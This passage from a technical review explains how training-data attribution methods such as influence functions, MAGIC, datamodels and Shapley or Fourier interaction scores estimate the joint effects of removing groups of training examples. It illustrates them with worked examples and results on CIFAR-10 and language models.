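The main additive methods for image networks differ in how they score each example. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a simpler model that is linear around the trained parameters. It computes influence in that model from randomly compressed gradients and can average over several trained networks. TracIn, introduced by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, tracks how the loss on a test input changes across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. According to Basu and colleagues, such methods work well for interpreting predictions but, unlike the influence function,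 cannot estimate what would happen if data were left out.

Bae and colleagues addressed a different weakness of influence functions, which assume that training has reached a unique minimum. Unrolled differentiation avoids this assumption by working backwards through the actual training steps, using the chain rule to find how a slightly smaller weight on one example would have changed every later step. This normally requires storing the parameters from every step. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only six checkpoints. They report that it predicted the effects of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods, in tasks that included image classification. SOURCE still gives each example one score and sums the scores over a group.

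*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also works backwards through training, but it recovers every intermediate state and so computes exactly how the final output responds to a tiny change in each example's weight. The only remaining approximation is the straight-line extrapolation from that tiny change to complete removal. Each test input needs a separate backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

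Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same examples always gives the same model and the test has no retraining noise. MAGIC predicts how that model would have turned out with different data, whereas earlier methods predict an average over models.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 500 test images, ten seeds, and 300 retrained models for each removed fraction. It also tested SPELL, a variant that estimates the scores for all 500 test images from far fewer backward passes. The results below are for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with the loss as the output and the seed fixed.

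| Method | Training images removed | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods (TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence-function method) | 1% | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | 1% | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | 5% | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| SPELL, 50 backward passes | 1% | 0.34 | Chen and colleagues |
| SPELL, 50 backward passes | 5% | 0.27 | Chen and colleagues |

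The comparison with TRAK is a little unfair, because TRAK is designed to predict an average over seeds and the test measures predictions about one seed. Even so, MAGIC shows that additive scores can rank random groups of 500 images very well in a deep network. Earlier methods therefore did poorly at this size mostly because of the scores they used, not because of an inherent problem with adding scores.

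The result depends on how the network was trained. MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights makes only a small change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training procedures are not smooth, and that no additive method can predict well for such procedures. Researchers can often find a smooth version of a procedure, or start from a network that has already trained for a few hundred steps. In the second case, the scores leave out whatever the data contributed during those first steps.

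### Why the score falls when more data is removed

MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the images instead of 1%. Squaring these correlations suggests that the summed scores capture roughly 83% of the variation when 1% of the images are removed and 60% when 5% are. Ilyas and Engstrom saw a similar decline as they removed up to 20%, and they attribute it to curvature, which makes a straight-line extrapolation less accurate with distance.

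Errors in the single scores can't easily explain the decline. Chen and colleagues prove that, over random subsets of a given size, the Pearson correlation between two sums of scores equals the correlation between the two lists of single scores, because the number of images removed cancels out. If every image had a fixed true effect and these effects added up, inaccurate scores would therefore lower the LDS about equally at 1% and at 5%. Retraining noise can't explain the decline either, because the seed was fixed. The remaining explanation is a departure from additivity that grows with the size of the group.

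Some of this departure may have little to do with training images that duplicate or complement one another. The output measured was the loss, which is curved, and the margin might behave more linearly. A single network with a fixed seed may also respond erratically to changes in its data, in ways that averaging over seeds would remove. The decline isn't universal. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories, MAGIC's LDS was above 0.99 at both fractions.

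### Groups that random subsets miss

A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) is good evidence that effects are nearly additive for random subsets of the size tested, but weak evidence about any particular small group, because a random subset rarely leaves out every member of that group.

| Fraction removed | Chance of removing both members of a pair | Chance of removing all ten members of a cluster |
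|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 5% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10¹³ |
| 50% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,000 |

An additive method could achieve a rank correlation close to 1 even if it underestimated, by a factor of five, the joint effect of the two near-identical dog pictures that made a classifier label a cat "dog". If researchers test 300 random subsets, each with 1% of the images removed, there is a 97% chance that none of the removals includes both pictures. Even if one did, misplacing one subset out of 300 would hardly change the rank correlation.

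The LDS detects weak interactions spread over the whole dataset better than strong interactions confined to a few images, which have almost no effect on it. Removing 500 images removes about 125,000 pairs, and removing 2,500 removes about 3.1 million, so tiny interactions can add up to a visible error. The tests of MAGIC therefore leave out the groups where sums have the most opportunity to fail, the coherent ones that Koh and colleagues examined in linear classifiers.

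### Reasons for a low score

Interactions between examples are only one of several possible causes of a low LDS. Inaccurate single-example scores can also lower it, as the results for SPELL show. Chen and colleagues tested SPELL on the same retrained networks and subsets as MAGIC, so the interactions were identical and there was no retraining noise. SPELL's LDS at 1% was 0.34, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC, purely because its scores were less accurate.

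Approximate scores can correctly identify the top example but still be wrong further down the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compares approximate and exact rankings on CIFAR-10, using 100 training images, 100 test images and a model with 1,800 parameters. The two rankings agreed on the training image with the highest positive influence for 74 test images. They agreed on the top five for six test images, and on the top ten for none.

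Noise lowers the LDS when the seeds vary. If a method predicted the average output perfectly, its correlation with an average over n training runs would be

1/√(1 + r/n)

where r is the ratio of noise to signal in a single run. With the median r of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues found for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would reach only 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.98 with 100. These are Pearson correlations, but the rank correlations should be similar. An LDS of 0.77 could thus come from flawless predictions and noisy retraining, or, as in the tests of MAGIC with 5% removed, from noise-free retraining and effects that don't add up.

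Bae and colleagues also tested removing chosen groups instead of random ones. For each of 100 correctly classified test inputs, they removed the training examples with the highest positive scores, retrained the model several times, and checked whether it now tended to misclassify the input. This is closer to what someone investigating a prediction would do. But single-example scores still determine which examples to remove, so the test may never remove a redundant group whose members all have low scores.

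## How can gradient-based estimates include interactions?

Influence functions make two linear approximations, one of the shift in the parameters and one of the output's response to that shift, and both leave out interactions. A method can try to include interactions by correcting either approximation or both, but correcting the response helps little if the estimated shift is badly wrong.

### Correcting the parameter shift

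As long as the group doesn't supply all the curvature in any direction, the Newton step for the whole group equals a series:

(H − H_R)⁻¹ Σ_R g_i = (I + A + A² + …) H⁻¹ Σ_R g_i, where A = H⁻¹H_R

As before, H is the Hessian of the full training objective, H_R is the group's contribution to it, and g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. The influence function keeps only I. A includes interactions by combining each member's gradient with the curvature of the whole group.

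Basu, You and Feizi proposed a second-order influence function for groups in 2020. Choi and colleagues describe it as approximating, to second order, how the parameters change with the group's weight. If every loss is quadratic, an expansion of this kind keeps only the first two terms of the series, I and A. This is nearly exact when the group supplies a tenth of the curvature in the relevant direction, because the two terms then sum to 1.1 and the full series to 1.111.

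For the two copies of one example, A is 4/4.2, or 0.952. The first two terms of the series add up to only 1.952, while the full series adds up to 21. Each term is only about 5% smaller than the one before, so an estimate within 5% of the truth would need 62 terms.

Rubinstein and Hopkins call their single-example Newton steps rescaled influence functions. For the two copies, these steps equal the exact leave-one-out effects, but their sum, 0.087, does not include the interaction. The adjustment for group size, n/(n − k), would not help either, because in a dataset of 50,000 it multiplies the estimate for a pair by only 1.00004.

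Only the Newton step for the whole group gives the true shift of 0.952, but it takes far more computation when there are many groups to score. An influence function needs one large calculation, H⁻¹∇f, for each test output. Each training example's score is then a dot product, and a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. A Newton step needs a new calculation with (H − H_R)⁻¹ for every group, which is reasonable for checking a group already under suspicion but not for searching through 1.25 billion pairs.

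### Correcting the output's response

Heo and colleagues keep the influence function's parameter shift and correct what happens afterwards. They approximate the output near the trained parameters as a quadratic instead of a straight line. Write d_i = H⁻¹g_i for the predicted shift from removing example i, and H_f for the Hessian of the output. The estimated change is then

f(S without R) − f(S) ≈ Σ_i ∇f · d_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j d_i · H_f d_j

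with every sum running over the members of R. The terms in which i and j are the same example belong to that example alone. The terms for two different examples, a and b, add up to

κ(a, b) = d_a · H_f d_b

This is the estimate's value for the pair interaction.

The correction is exact in the earlier example, where the output is the square of one parameter. The parameter starts at 1, and each of two removals raises it by 1. The slope and H_f are both 2, so the estimated effect of each removal alone is 2 + 1 = 3, and κ is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The estimated joint effect is therefore 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is correct, while the influence function predicted 4.

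It does not correct the estimate for the two copies. Suppose the output is the loss (1 − t)² on a test example whose correct value is 1. Removing both copies lowers t from 0.952 to 0, which raises the loss by 0.998.

| Estimate of the shift | Fall in t | Rise in loss, output as a straight line | Rise in loss, output as a quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
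| Second-order expansion | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Rescaled influence functions | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Newton step for the group | 0.952 | 0.091 | 0.998 |

The estimate by Heo and colleagues is the 0.006 in the top row. It is about 1.5 times the plain influence estimate but more than 150 times too small, because it starts from a shift that is 21 times too small. The Newton step alone gives 0.091, which is eleven times too small. An accurate estimate needs both corrections. One could also skip the quadratic and evaluate the loss at the parameters that the Newton step predicts, but this requires running the model once for each group.

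If the output is t itself, H_f is zero and so is κ, although the true interaction is −0.866. κ is also zero for any other output that is linear in the parameters, such as the score a linear classifier computes before applying the loss. So κ can't detect masking in least squares, where all of the interaction comes from the parameter shift. A deep network's margin is nonlinear in the parameters, so κ can be nonzero there, but Heo and colleagues tested losses and likelihoods rather than margins.

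### How labels determine the sign

For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues prove a formula for κ that separates the labels from the features. Let p_i be the predicted probability that example i belongs to class 1, y_i its label (0 or 1) and x_i its features. The gradient of the loss on the example is (p_i − y_i)x_i, and substituting this into the definition of κ gives

κ(a, b) = (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) × (x_a · M x_b), where M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹

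A probability lies between 0 and 1, so p − y is negative when the label is 1 and positive when it is 0. The product of the two differences is therefore positive when the labels agree and negative when they don't. The last factor measures how similar the features are, with weights that depend on the trained model and the test loss.

When that similarity is positive, matching labels make κ positive. For a loss, a positive κ means that the second example helps less once the first is in the training set. Similar examples are redundant if their labels match and complementary if their labels differ.

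Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of being a cat of 0.8 and 0.9 to two similar photographs of cats, and 0.3 to a similar photograph of a dog. Subtracting the labels (1 for cat, 0 for dog) gives differences of −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The label factor, which is the product of two differences, is 0.02 for the two cats and −0.06 for the first cat and the dog.

When the model fits an example well, p − y is close to zero and so is κ, even though the interaction may be large. For example, two near-duplicates may fit well because each supports the other's label, and removing both can then have a far larger effect than the sum of their individual estimates.

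The theorem applies to the estimate, not to retraining. Its result has the same sign as the interaction in the exact least-squares example of the cat and the dog on grass, but that interaction came entirely from the parameter shift, and κ would have been zero.

### One prediction or many

The formula has a consequence for anyone who wants to explain a single prediction. If the output is the loss on one test photograph, M reduces to a simple form and

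κ(a, b) = p(1 − p) s_a s_b

Here p is the predicted probability for the test photograph, and s_a and s_b are the influence function's predictions of how much removing a or b changes the photograph's score. So κ is just a product of two single-example influence scores and contains no information about the pair beyond what those scores already provide.

Suppose the test photograph's score is 2 in favour of the correct class, and the influence function predicts that removing either of two training images would lower it by 0.5. If both are removed, the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.119, and the quadratic estimate is 0.172. Adding the two score changes and computing the loss at the resulting score of 1 gives a rise of 0.186, without a second-order formula. If the two images are near-duplicates and removing both would actually lower the score by 5, all three estimates are far too low.

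When the loss is an average over many test photographs, κ is the average of these products. Two training images then have a large κ if they affect the same test photographs in the same direction, and a κ near zero if they affect different ones. This adds information that the images' average scores lack, since two images with equal averages may help with the same photographs or with different ones. But κ then measures overlap across the test set, not how the two images jointly cause one prediction.

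### From logistic regression to image networks

Heo and colleagues extend the formula to deep classifiers by replacing the features with the gradients of the network's class scores. With more than two classes, the difference between prediction and label becomes a vector with one entry per class. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 − δ and spreads δ evenly over the other C − 1 classes. The dot product of two examples' vectors is then δ²C/(C − 1) if they belong to the same class and −δ²C/(C − 1)² if they don't. With ten classes, the redundancy within a class is nine times as strong as the complementarity between classes.

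Errors are rarely spread so evenly. If the network confuses cats only with dogs, the same calculation gives 2δ² for two cats and −2δ² for a cat and a dog, which are equal in magnitude. The sign rule also depends on similar photographs having similar gradients, which is plausible for a trained network but not guaranteed.

To see whether the pattern appears in practice, Heo and colleagues averaged κ over pairs of images within each class and between each pair of classes. They used logistic regression on MNIST, a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. On all three, the highest averages came from pairs within a single class, and the lowest from visually similar images in different classes. This matches the theorem and suggests that the approximations used to extend it to deep networks preserve the pattern. However, these are averages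 of estimated κ rather than of interactions measured by retraining.

### Tests on groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues did compare their estimates with retraining for whole groups. They used six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST
- a small fully connected network on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, one on the strength of concrete and one on the progression of Parkinson's disease
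- ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10

For each combination, they built 50 groups. Each group consisted of a random training example and its 399 nearest neighbours, with distance measured between the model's output probabilities (or between its predictions, for regression). The concrete dataset is small, so its groups had only 100 members. They retrained the model from scratch without each group and ranked the groups by the change in average test loss.

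The rank correlation for summed influence functions ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, improving it by up to 0.67. Summed scores from TRAK and TracIn did about as well as summed influence functions.

The second-order expansion of Basu, You and Feizi was unstable. Adding it to the new estimate either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues argue that the second-order term can be erratic because a network's parameters may not change smoothly as a group of training examples is down-weighted, whereas the test loss is a smooth function of the parameters. They also note that Basu, You and Feizi reported worse results on non-linear models.

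This test covers coherent groups, which the random subsets used to compute the linear datamodeling score almost never include. All the groups for a given dataset were the same size, so a method couldn't get a high correlation by ranking large groups above small ones. With 50 groups, a correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so chance could explain modest differences between methods but not an improvement of 0.67.

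However, the design favours an interaction term in two ways. First, Heo and colleagues chose highly similar groups because earlier work had shown that sums fail on them, so the improvement on ordinary groups is probably smaller. Second, the output was the average test loss, whose gradient tends to be small because training minimises the average loss on data of the same kind. If the output were the training loss, its gradient would be zero at an unpenalised minimum, so influence functions would predict no effect for any group and the whole effect would come from curvature. A single photograph's loss usually has a much larger gradient relative to its curvature, so the interaction term adds less.

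The groups were also not clusters of near-duplicates. A network gives many ordinary cat photographs almost the same output probabilities. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so even if all 400 members of a group belong to one class, 92% of that class remains. We can therefore learn little from the results about cases where a few images supply nearly all the evidence for one prediction. The two-copies calculation suggests that κ would be much too small in those cases. The comparison also left out rescaled influence functions and the Newton step for the whole group, so it doesn't show how much a better parameter shift would have helped.

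### Choosing training data

The interaction term can also guide the choice of new training data. Adding examples instead of removing them reverses the sign of the straight-line term, while the quadratic term keeps its sign. When Heo and colleagues add example i to a set they have already chosen, the predicted change in loss is

−∇f · d_i + ½κ(i, i) + Σ_j κ(i, j)

where j runs over the examples chosen so far. The sum at the end is a penalty for resembling them. The researchers choose one example at a time, always taking the one that lowers the predicted loss most.

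The first experiment trained a small network on between 500 and 5,000 images chosen from a pool of 5,000. On both MNIST and FashionMNIST, choosing the images with the best individual influence scores led to a higher test loss than choosing at random. When the set was small, the images with the best scores came mostly from a few classes, and a network can't learn a class that is missing from its training set. With the interaction term, the chosen images covered the classes about as evenly as a random sample, and the trained networks had the lowest test loss of any method tested.

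In a larger experiment, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, they chose 5% of about 270,000 examples of instructions with answers as training data.

| Method of choosing | Mean score over seven tasks | Score on GSM8K (arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest summed influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
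| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |
| Best other method | 61.8 | 58.4 |

The "best other method" differs between the columns, but both methods look for training examples whose internal representations resemble those of the task. Selection with interactions was the best method on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all seven. It took only about 50 seconds more per task, on top of some 31 GPU-hours.

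The comparison with summed influence is fair because both methods used the same gradients and preliminary model. It shows that accounting for redundancy makes influence scores much more useful. It is weaker evidence that κ is accurate, because a cruder penalty on similar examples might also have kept the method from selecting only a few kinds of data.

### Separate weights for parts of a group

Choi and colleagues return to the parameter shift and measure how much the scores within a group vary, because large scores can cancel to a sum near zero. Their measure is half the variance of the scores. It is 0.0025 for scores of 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0, and 10.25 for scores of 5, −5, 4 and −4, though both groups sum to zero. They call it projected Bregman information, after Bregman divergences, a family of generalised squared distances. They prove that, in the geometry of these divergences, each group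 member corresponds to a point, the usual group estimate is the average of the points, and the measure describes how widely the points spread in their effect on the chosen output.

When small groups were removed, the summed estimate tended to have a larger error if the spread was wider. For random groups of 1% of the training data, the median rank correlation between the spread and the squared error was 0.865 for logistic regression on photographs of dogs and fish, 0.701 for a small network on MNIST, and 0.525 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For groups of 50%, all three correlations were below 0.15. The link is only empirical, because examples with opposite effects do not have to interact.

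To improve the estimate, Choi and colleagues split the group into clusters of examples with similar gradients. The summed influence of each cluster gives one direction in which the parameters might move. The usual estimate adds these directions with a weight of 1 each, while the new one chooses the weights jointly, using the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. In effect, it is a Newton step restricted to combinations of these few directions.

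With a single cluster, the method can only scale the usual estimate up or down. That is enough for the two copies, where the best weight is 21 and the estimated shift is exactly 0.952. But a group might contain ten near-duplicates and 490 unrelated images. The duplicates may need a weight of 20 while the others need a weight close to 1, so no single weight suits both. Two clusters could provide the two weights if the clustering separates the duplicates from the rest.

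The clusters can differ greatly in size, as in one group of 6,000 MNIST digits where one cluster had 5,997 members and the other had three. Across 100 such groups, dropping the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636. R² here compares predicted and reference changes without rescaling, so unlike a rank correlation, it is lowered by predictions that are too small.

| Model and share removed | Summed influence | One weight | Two weights | Unrestricted step |
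|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Small network, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

All figures are median R² values over individual test images. The unrestricted step uses the same curvature but can move in any direction. For ResNet-9, a single common weight gives most of the gain, which suggests that much of the summed estimate's error was in its scale. This would be expected for random groups, whose members are mostly unrelated.

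In this experiment, Choi and colleagues compared their predictions with reference values from the proximal Bregman response function, which Bae, Ng and colleagues used in 2022 to explain what influence functions estimate in neural networks. The method starts from the trained network and subtracts the group's losses from an objective that penalises changes in the network's parameters or in its outputs on the training data. The parameters that minimise this objective serve as the reference. This involves no retraining from random weights, so there is no retraining noise.

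The choice of reference matters a great deal. When 1% of the images were removed, summed influence functions had a median rank correlation of 0.986 with this reference for ResNet-9. Against actual retraining with the same fraction removed, an influence-function method reached only about 0.25 in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Choi and colleagues computed the inverse curvature more precisely and kept parameter shifts small with a strong penalty. Still, the contrast suggests that the cluster weights don't correct most of the gap between influence functions and real retraining. The Newton-type steps also assume that the output changes linearly with the parameters, so even an exact parameter shift would give 0.091 instead of 0.998 in the two-copies example.

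### Cheaper penalties and Shapley scores

For very large training sets, Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, use a simpler interaction term. They summarise each training text in a short list of numbers, φ_i, taken from a language model's last hidden layer and its prediction errors. The score of a set is the sum of its members' relevance scores minus a penalty based on

‖Σφ_i‖² = Σ‖φ_i‖² + 2 Σ_{i<j} φ_i · φ_j

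Texts that push the model in similar directions have a positive product and increase the penalty, while opposing texts reduce it. The penalty comes from a lower bound on how much one training step improves the model, which assumes only that the curvature of the test loss never exceeds some constant. It replaces H_f with that constant in every direction, so it is easy to compute but doesn't account for which directions matter for a particular output. The constant is unknown in practice, so the researchers set the penalty's strength using separate development tasks.

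They tested the method by retraining a language model of 50 million parameters on many subsets of a text collection. Across five question-answering benchmarks, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. Without the penalty terms, the method's correlation fell to 0.086. Not all of that difference comes from interactions, because the penalty terms include each text's own squared length, ‖φ_i‖², which is additive.

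On one benchmark, SciQ, Min and colleagues varied the share of the data that each subset kept:

| Share of data kept | Rank correlation, relevance only | Rank correlation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The penalty made no difference when the subsets omitted only 1% of the texts. This fits the scaling argument from least squares. If each text has the same chance q of being left out, the expected single-text terms shrink in proportion to q and the expected pair terms in proportion to q².

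Min and colleagues also tested their approach on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabeled. It detected the wrong labels about as well as In-Run Data Shapley. Their approach scored 80.3%, and two versions of In-Run Data Shapley scored 80.3% and 80.0%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Detecting wrong labels means scoring images one at a time, so the result provides little evidence about groups.

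In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues published in 2025, instead uses Shapley values to account for joint effects. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution when examples are added to the training set in random order, so it reflects interactions but gives only one number per example. Computing it normally requires retraining on many subsets, but the in-run version assigns credit along a single training run. Heo and colleagues note that it therefore measures what examples contributed during that run, not what would happen if the model were retrained without them.

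Exact Shapley values give the correct effect of removing all the copies, but can be far off for removing only some of them. Whichever of the two copies is added first raises t by 0.909 and the other raises it by 0.043, so each has a value of 0.476, and the two values sum to the true joint effect of 0.952. With 100 copies, each has a value of 0.010, and the values again sum to the effect of removing them all. But summing the values of 50 copies gives a predicted drop in t of 0.50, when the true drop is 0.001. The copies are identical, so they must all have the same score, and no single score gives the right sum for both 50 copies and 100.

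## How can joint effects be learned from many retrained models?

Fixed scores for each example cannot predict both the effect of removing 50 identical copies and the effect of removing 100, but a function of the whole training subset can. A datamodel is such a function. To fit one, researchers train models on many random subsets, record each model's margin on the test photograph, and fit a function that predicts the margin from the list of examples in the subset. They then compare its predictions with the outputs of models trained on new subsets. The choice of function determines whether a datamodel can represent interactions.

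### Linear datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues chose the simplest function. Let z_i be 1 if training image i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. A linear datamodel predicts

margin ≈ w_0 + Σ w_i z_i

and the fit picks the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ|w_i|. This is called LASSO regression. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the expectation that a prediction depends on only some of the training images. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each test photograph, using models they had held out of the fit. The penalty matters a great deal: without it, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new subsets worse than a fit to 10,000 models with the best λ.

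The 300,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 gave a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. A machine with eight GPUs can train 40,000 of these models a day, so training them all takes about a week. The researchers also trained 150,000 models on halves of Functional Map of the World, which has 21,404 satellite photographs for training. In both cases, the unit of attribution is a single training image.

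For new subsets of CIFAR-10, predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with margins averaged over retrainings. This figure pools thousands of test photographs, so some of the correlation must come from easy photographs having high margins whatever the subset. But the correlation was also strong for individual photographs.

In a harder test, the researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. They chose the groups in five ways, including by highest weight, lowest weight and similarity to the test photograph. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite photographs, so additive weights can work well even for groups that random sampling would almost never remove. However, the range of group sizes again makes a high correlation easier to reach, and a correlation pooled over many photographs could be high despite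 large errors for a few of them.

### What a weight averages over

Suppose that each image has an even chance of being in a subset, independently of the others. Without a penalty, the best weight for an image is then the average margin with the image minus the average margin without it. For a pair of images, with the rest of the subset fixed, each weight is the average of two effects: removing the image when its partner is present, and adding it when its partner is absent. Summing the two images' removal effects misstates their joint effect because of the interaction, and summing their addition effects misstates it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the errors cancel in the average. The two weights therefore sum to exactly the joint effect, even though the datamodel has no interaction term.

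For larger groups, the weights can sum to much less than the joint effect. Suppose any one of ten copies is enough to raise f from 0 to 1. A copy changes f only when the other nine are all absent, which happens in one of 512 random halves. The weights therefore sum to 10/512, or about 0.02, while the joint effect is 1. In practice the penalty would probably set weights this small to zero.

The weights also depend on the share of the data in each subset. If each image is present with probability p, the average effect is p for a member of a complementary pair and 1 − p for a member of a redundant pair. If effects were additive, the weights would be the same at every p. Ilyas and colleagues also trained models on subsets with 10%, 20% and 75% of CIFAR-10, and found that each resulting datamodel predicted some kinds of removal better than others. Interactions would produce such differences, but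 estimation error could also differ between the fits.

### Averaging over training sets of different sizes

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) averages over several values of p. The motivation was a data-poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, in which harmful training examples were planted to cause a particular mistake. Removing up to half of the training data at random left the mistake unchanged, so every leave-one-out effect was close to zero. The poison's effect appeared only in subsets containing 10% to 50% of the data, and nobody could have known that range in advance.

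The average marginal effect (AME) of a training example is the expected change in the model's output when that example is added to a random training subset. Each subset is drawn by picking p at random, usually from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then including each example with probability p. If p were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME would equal the Shapley value.

An ordinary regression on the z_i would not recover this average. When p is high, every example is more likely to be present, so the presence of one predicts the presence of the others. Lin and colleagues replace z_i with 1/p when the example is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent. These values average to zero for any p, which removes the correlation between examples. Multiplying a fitted weight by the average of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5.2 for their four probabilities, gives the AME. Values of p very close to 0 or 1 would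 make the replacements enormous, so they must be left out when estimating Shapley values this way.

The regression uses the same kind of penalty as a linear datamodel. If only k of N examples have any effect, the number of retrained models required grows like k log N. With k = 50 and N = 50,000, this is about 540 multiplied by a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Halving the error takes four times as many models. A unit can be one example or a whole source, such as everything one user contributed. Lin and colleagues extend the method to sources nested inside one another.

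For the ten copies, averaging over subset sizes helps, but doesn't solve the problem:

| Score | Value for each copy | Sum over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| Linear datamodel weight, random halves | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| AME, four probabilities | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 1 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the true joint effect of 1, and they are still wrong for removing just some of the copies.

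### Adding terms for pairs and larger groups

An exact description of f has to include terms for combinations of examples:

f(S) = c_0 + Σ c_i z_i + Σ c_ij z_i z_j + Σ c_ijk z_i z_j z_k + …

with sums over single examples, pairs, triples and so on. Every possible f has exactly one set of coefficients of this form. The size of the largest group with a nonzero coefficient is called the interaction degree. A linear datamodel has degree one.

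The interaction of a pair can depend on what else is in the training set. For a set C of other examples, define

Δ(C) = f(C with a and b) − f(C with a) − f(C with b) + f(C)

The pair interaction used so far takes C to be all the remaining training data. Other scores use different choices of C:

- The Möbius interaction takes C to be empty. For a pair, it equals the coefficient c_ab.
- The Banzhaf interaction averages Δ(C) over all possible sets C, with equal weight.
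- The Shapley interaction first picks the size of C, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random C of that size.

A Fourier coefficient is an average over all training subsets, with alternating signs. For a group T in a training set of n examples,

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where |S∩T| is the number of members of T in S.

Suppose the training data contains only the complementary pair, so f is 1 only if both examples are present. The Möbius interaction equals the original pair interaction, which is 1. The Fourier coefficient uses the same signs but divides by the number of subsets, which is four, so it is 1/4. The Banzhaf interaction is also 1, because C can only be the empty set.

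The scores separate once other examples are involved. If f is 1 only when four particular examples are all present, the interaction between two of them is 1 when the other two are present and 0 otherwise:

| Score for two of the four examples | Value |
|---|---|
| Interaction with all other data present | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 |
| Fourier coefficient | 1/16 |
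| Möbius interaction | 0 |

A report that two images "interact strongly" therefore means little without the name of the score.

The standard conversion is Banzhaf interaction = (−2)^|T| F(T), where |T| is the number of examples in T. For the complementary pair, this gives the correct value, 4 × 1/4 = 1. The conversion table in Butler and colleagues' appendix prints −2F(T), which would give −1/2 and make a complementary pair appear redundant. That formula is correct only when T contains a single example. It looks like a misprint, because the same table has the factor (−2)^|T| for a closely related score. The error should not affect their CIFAR-10 results, which use Möbius interactions.

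Calculating the scores is easy once f is known, but f has too many coefficients to estimate them all. CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion pairs of training images and about 21 trillion triples. Any practical method has to assume some structure in the coefficients.

### Boosted trees

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a strong interaction within a group comes with strong effects for smaller parts of the group. The method fits gradient-boosted trees to the retrained models' outputs. Each tree checks whether a particular example is in the subset, then checks another example chosen according to the result, and ends in a predicted margin. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

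Trees capture hierarchical interactions without listing all the pairs. For the complementary pair, a tree can first split the subsets by whether a is present. This split alone improves the prediction, because f averages 1/2 with a and 0 without it. The tree then needs to split on b only when a is present.

ProxySPEX next computes each tree's Fourier coefficients, working from the ends back to the first question. At a question about a, it averages the coefficients from the "absent" and "present" branches to get those for groups without a. It takes half the difference, absent minus present, to get the coefficients for the same groups with a added. In this tree, the branch without a has a constant of 0, and the branch with a has a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for b. Combining them gives a constant of 1/4, −1/4 for a, −1/4 for b and 1/4 for the pair, which matches the direct calculation.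 Finally, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and refits them by regression if that improves predictions on held-out data.

The method can miss interactions without a hierarchy. If f is 1 only when exactly one of two examples is present, neither example has any effect on average, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the fit. Boosted trees did badly in Butler and colleagues' simulations of random interactions among sets of five features with no smaller effects. Redundant and complementary groups do have a hierarchy, but the smaller effects weaken as the groups grow. For the ten copies, the first split would depend on a difference of 1/512 in the average of f.

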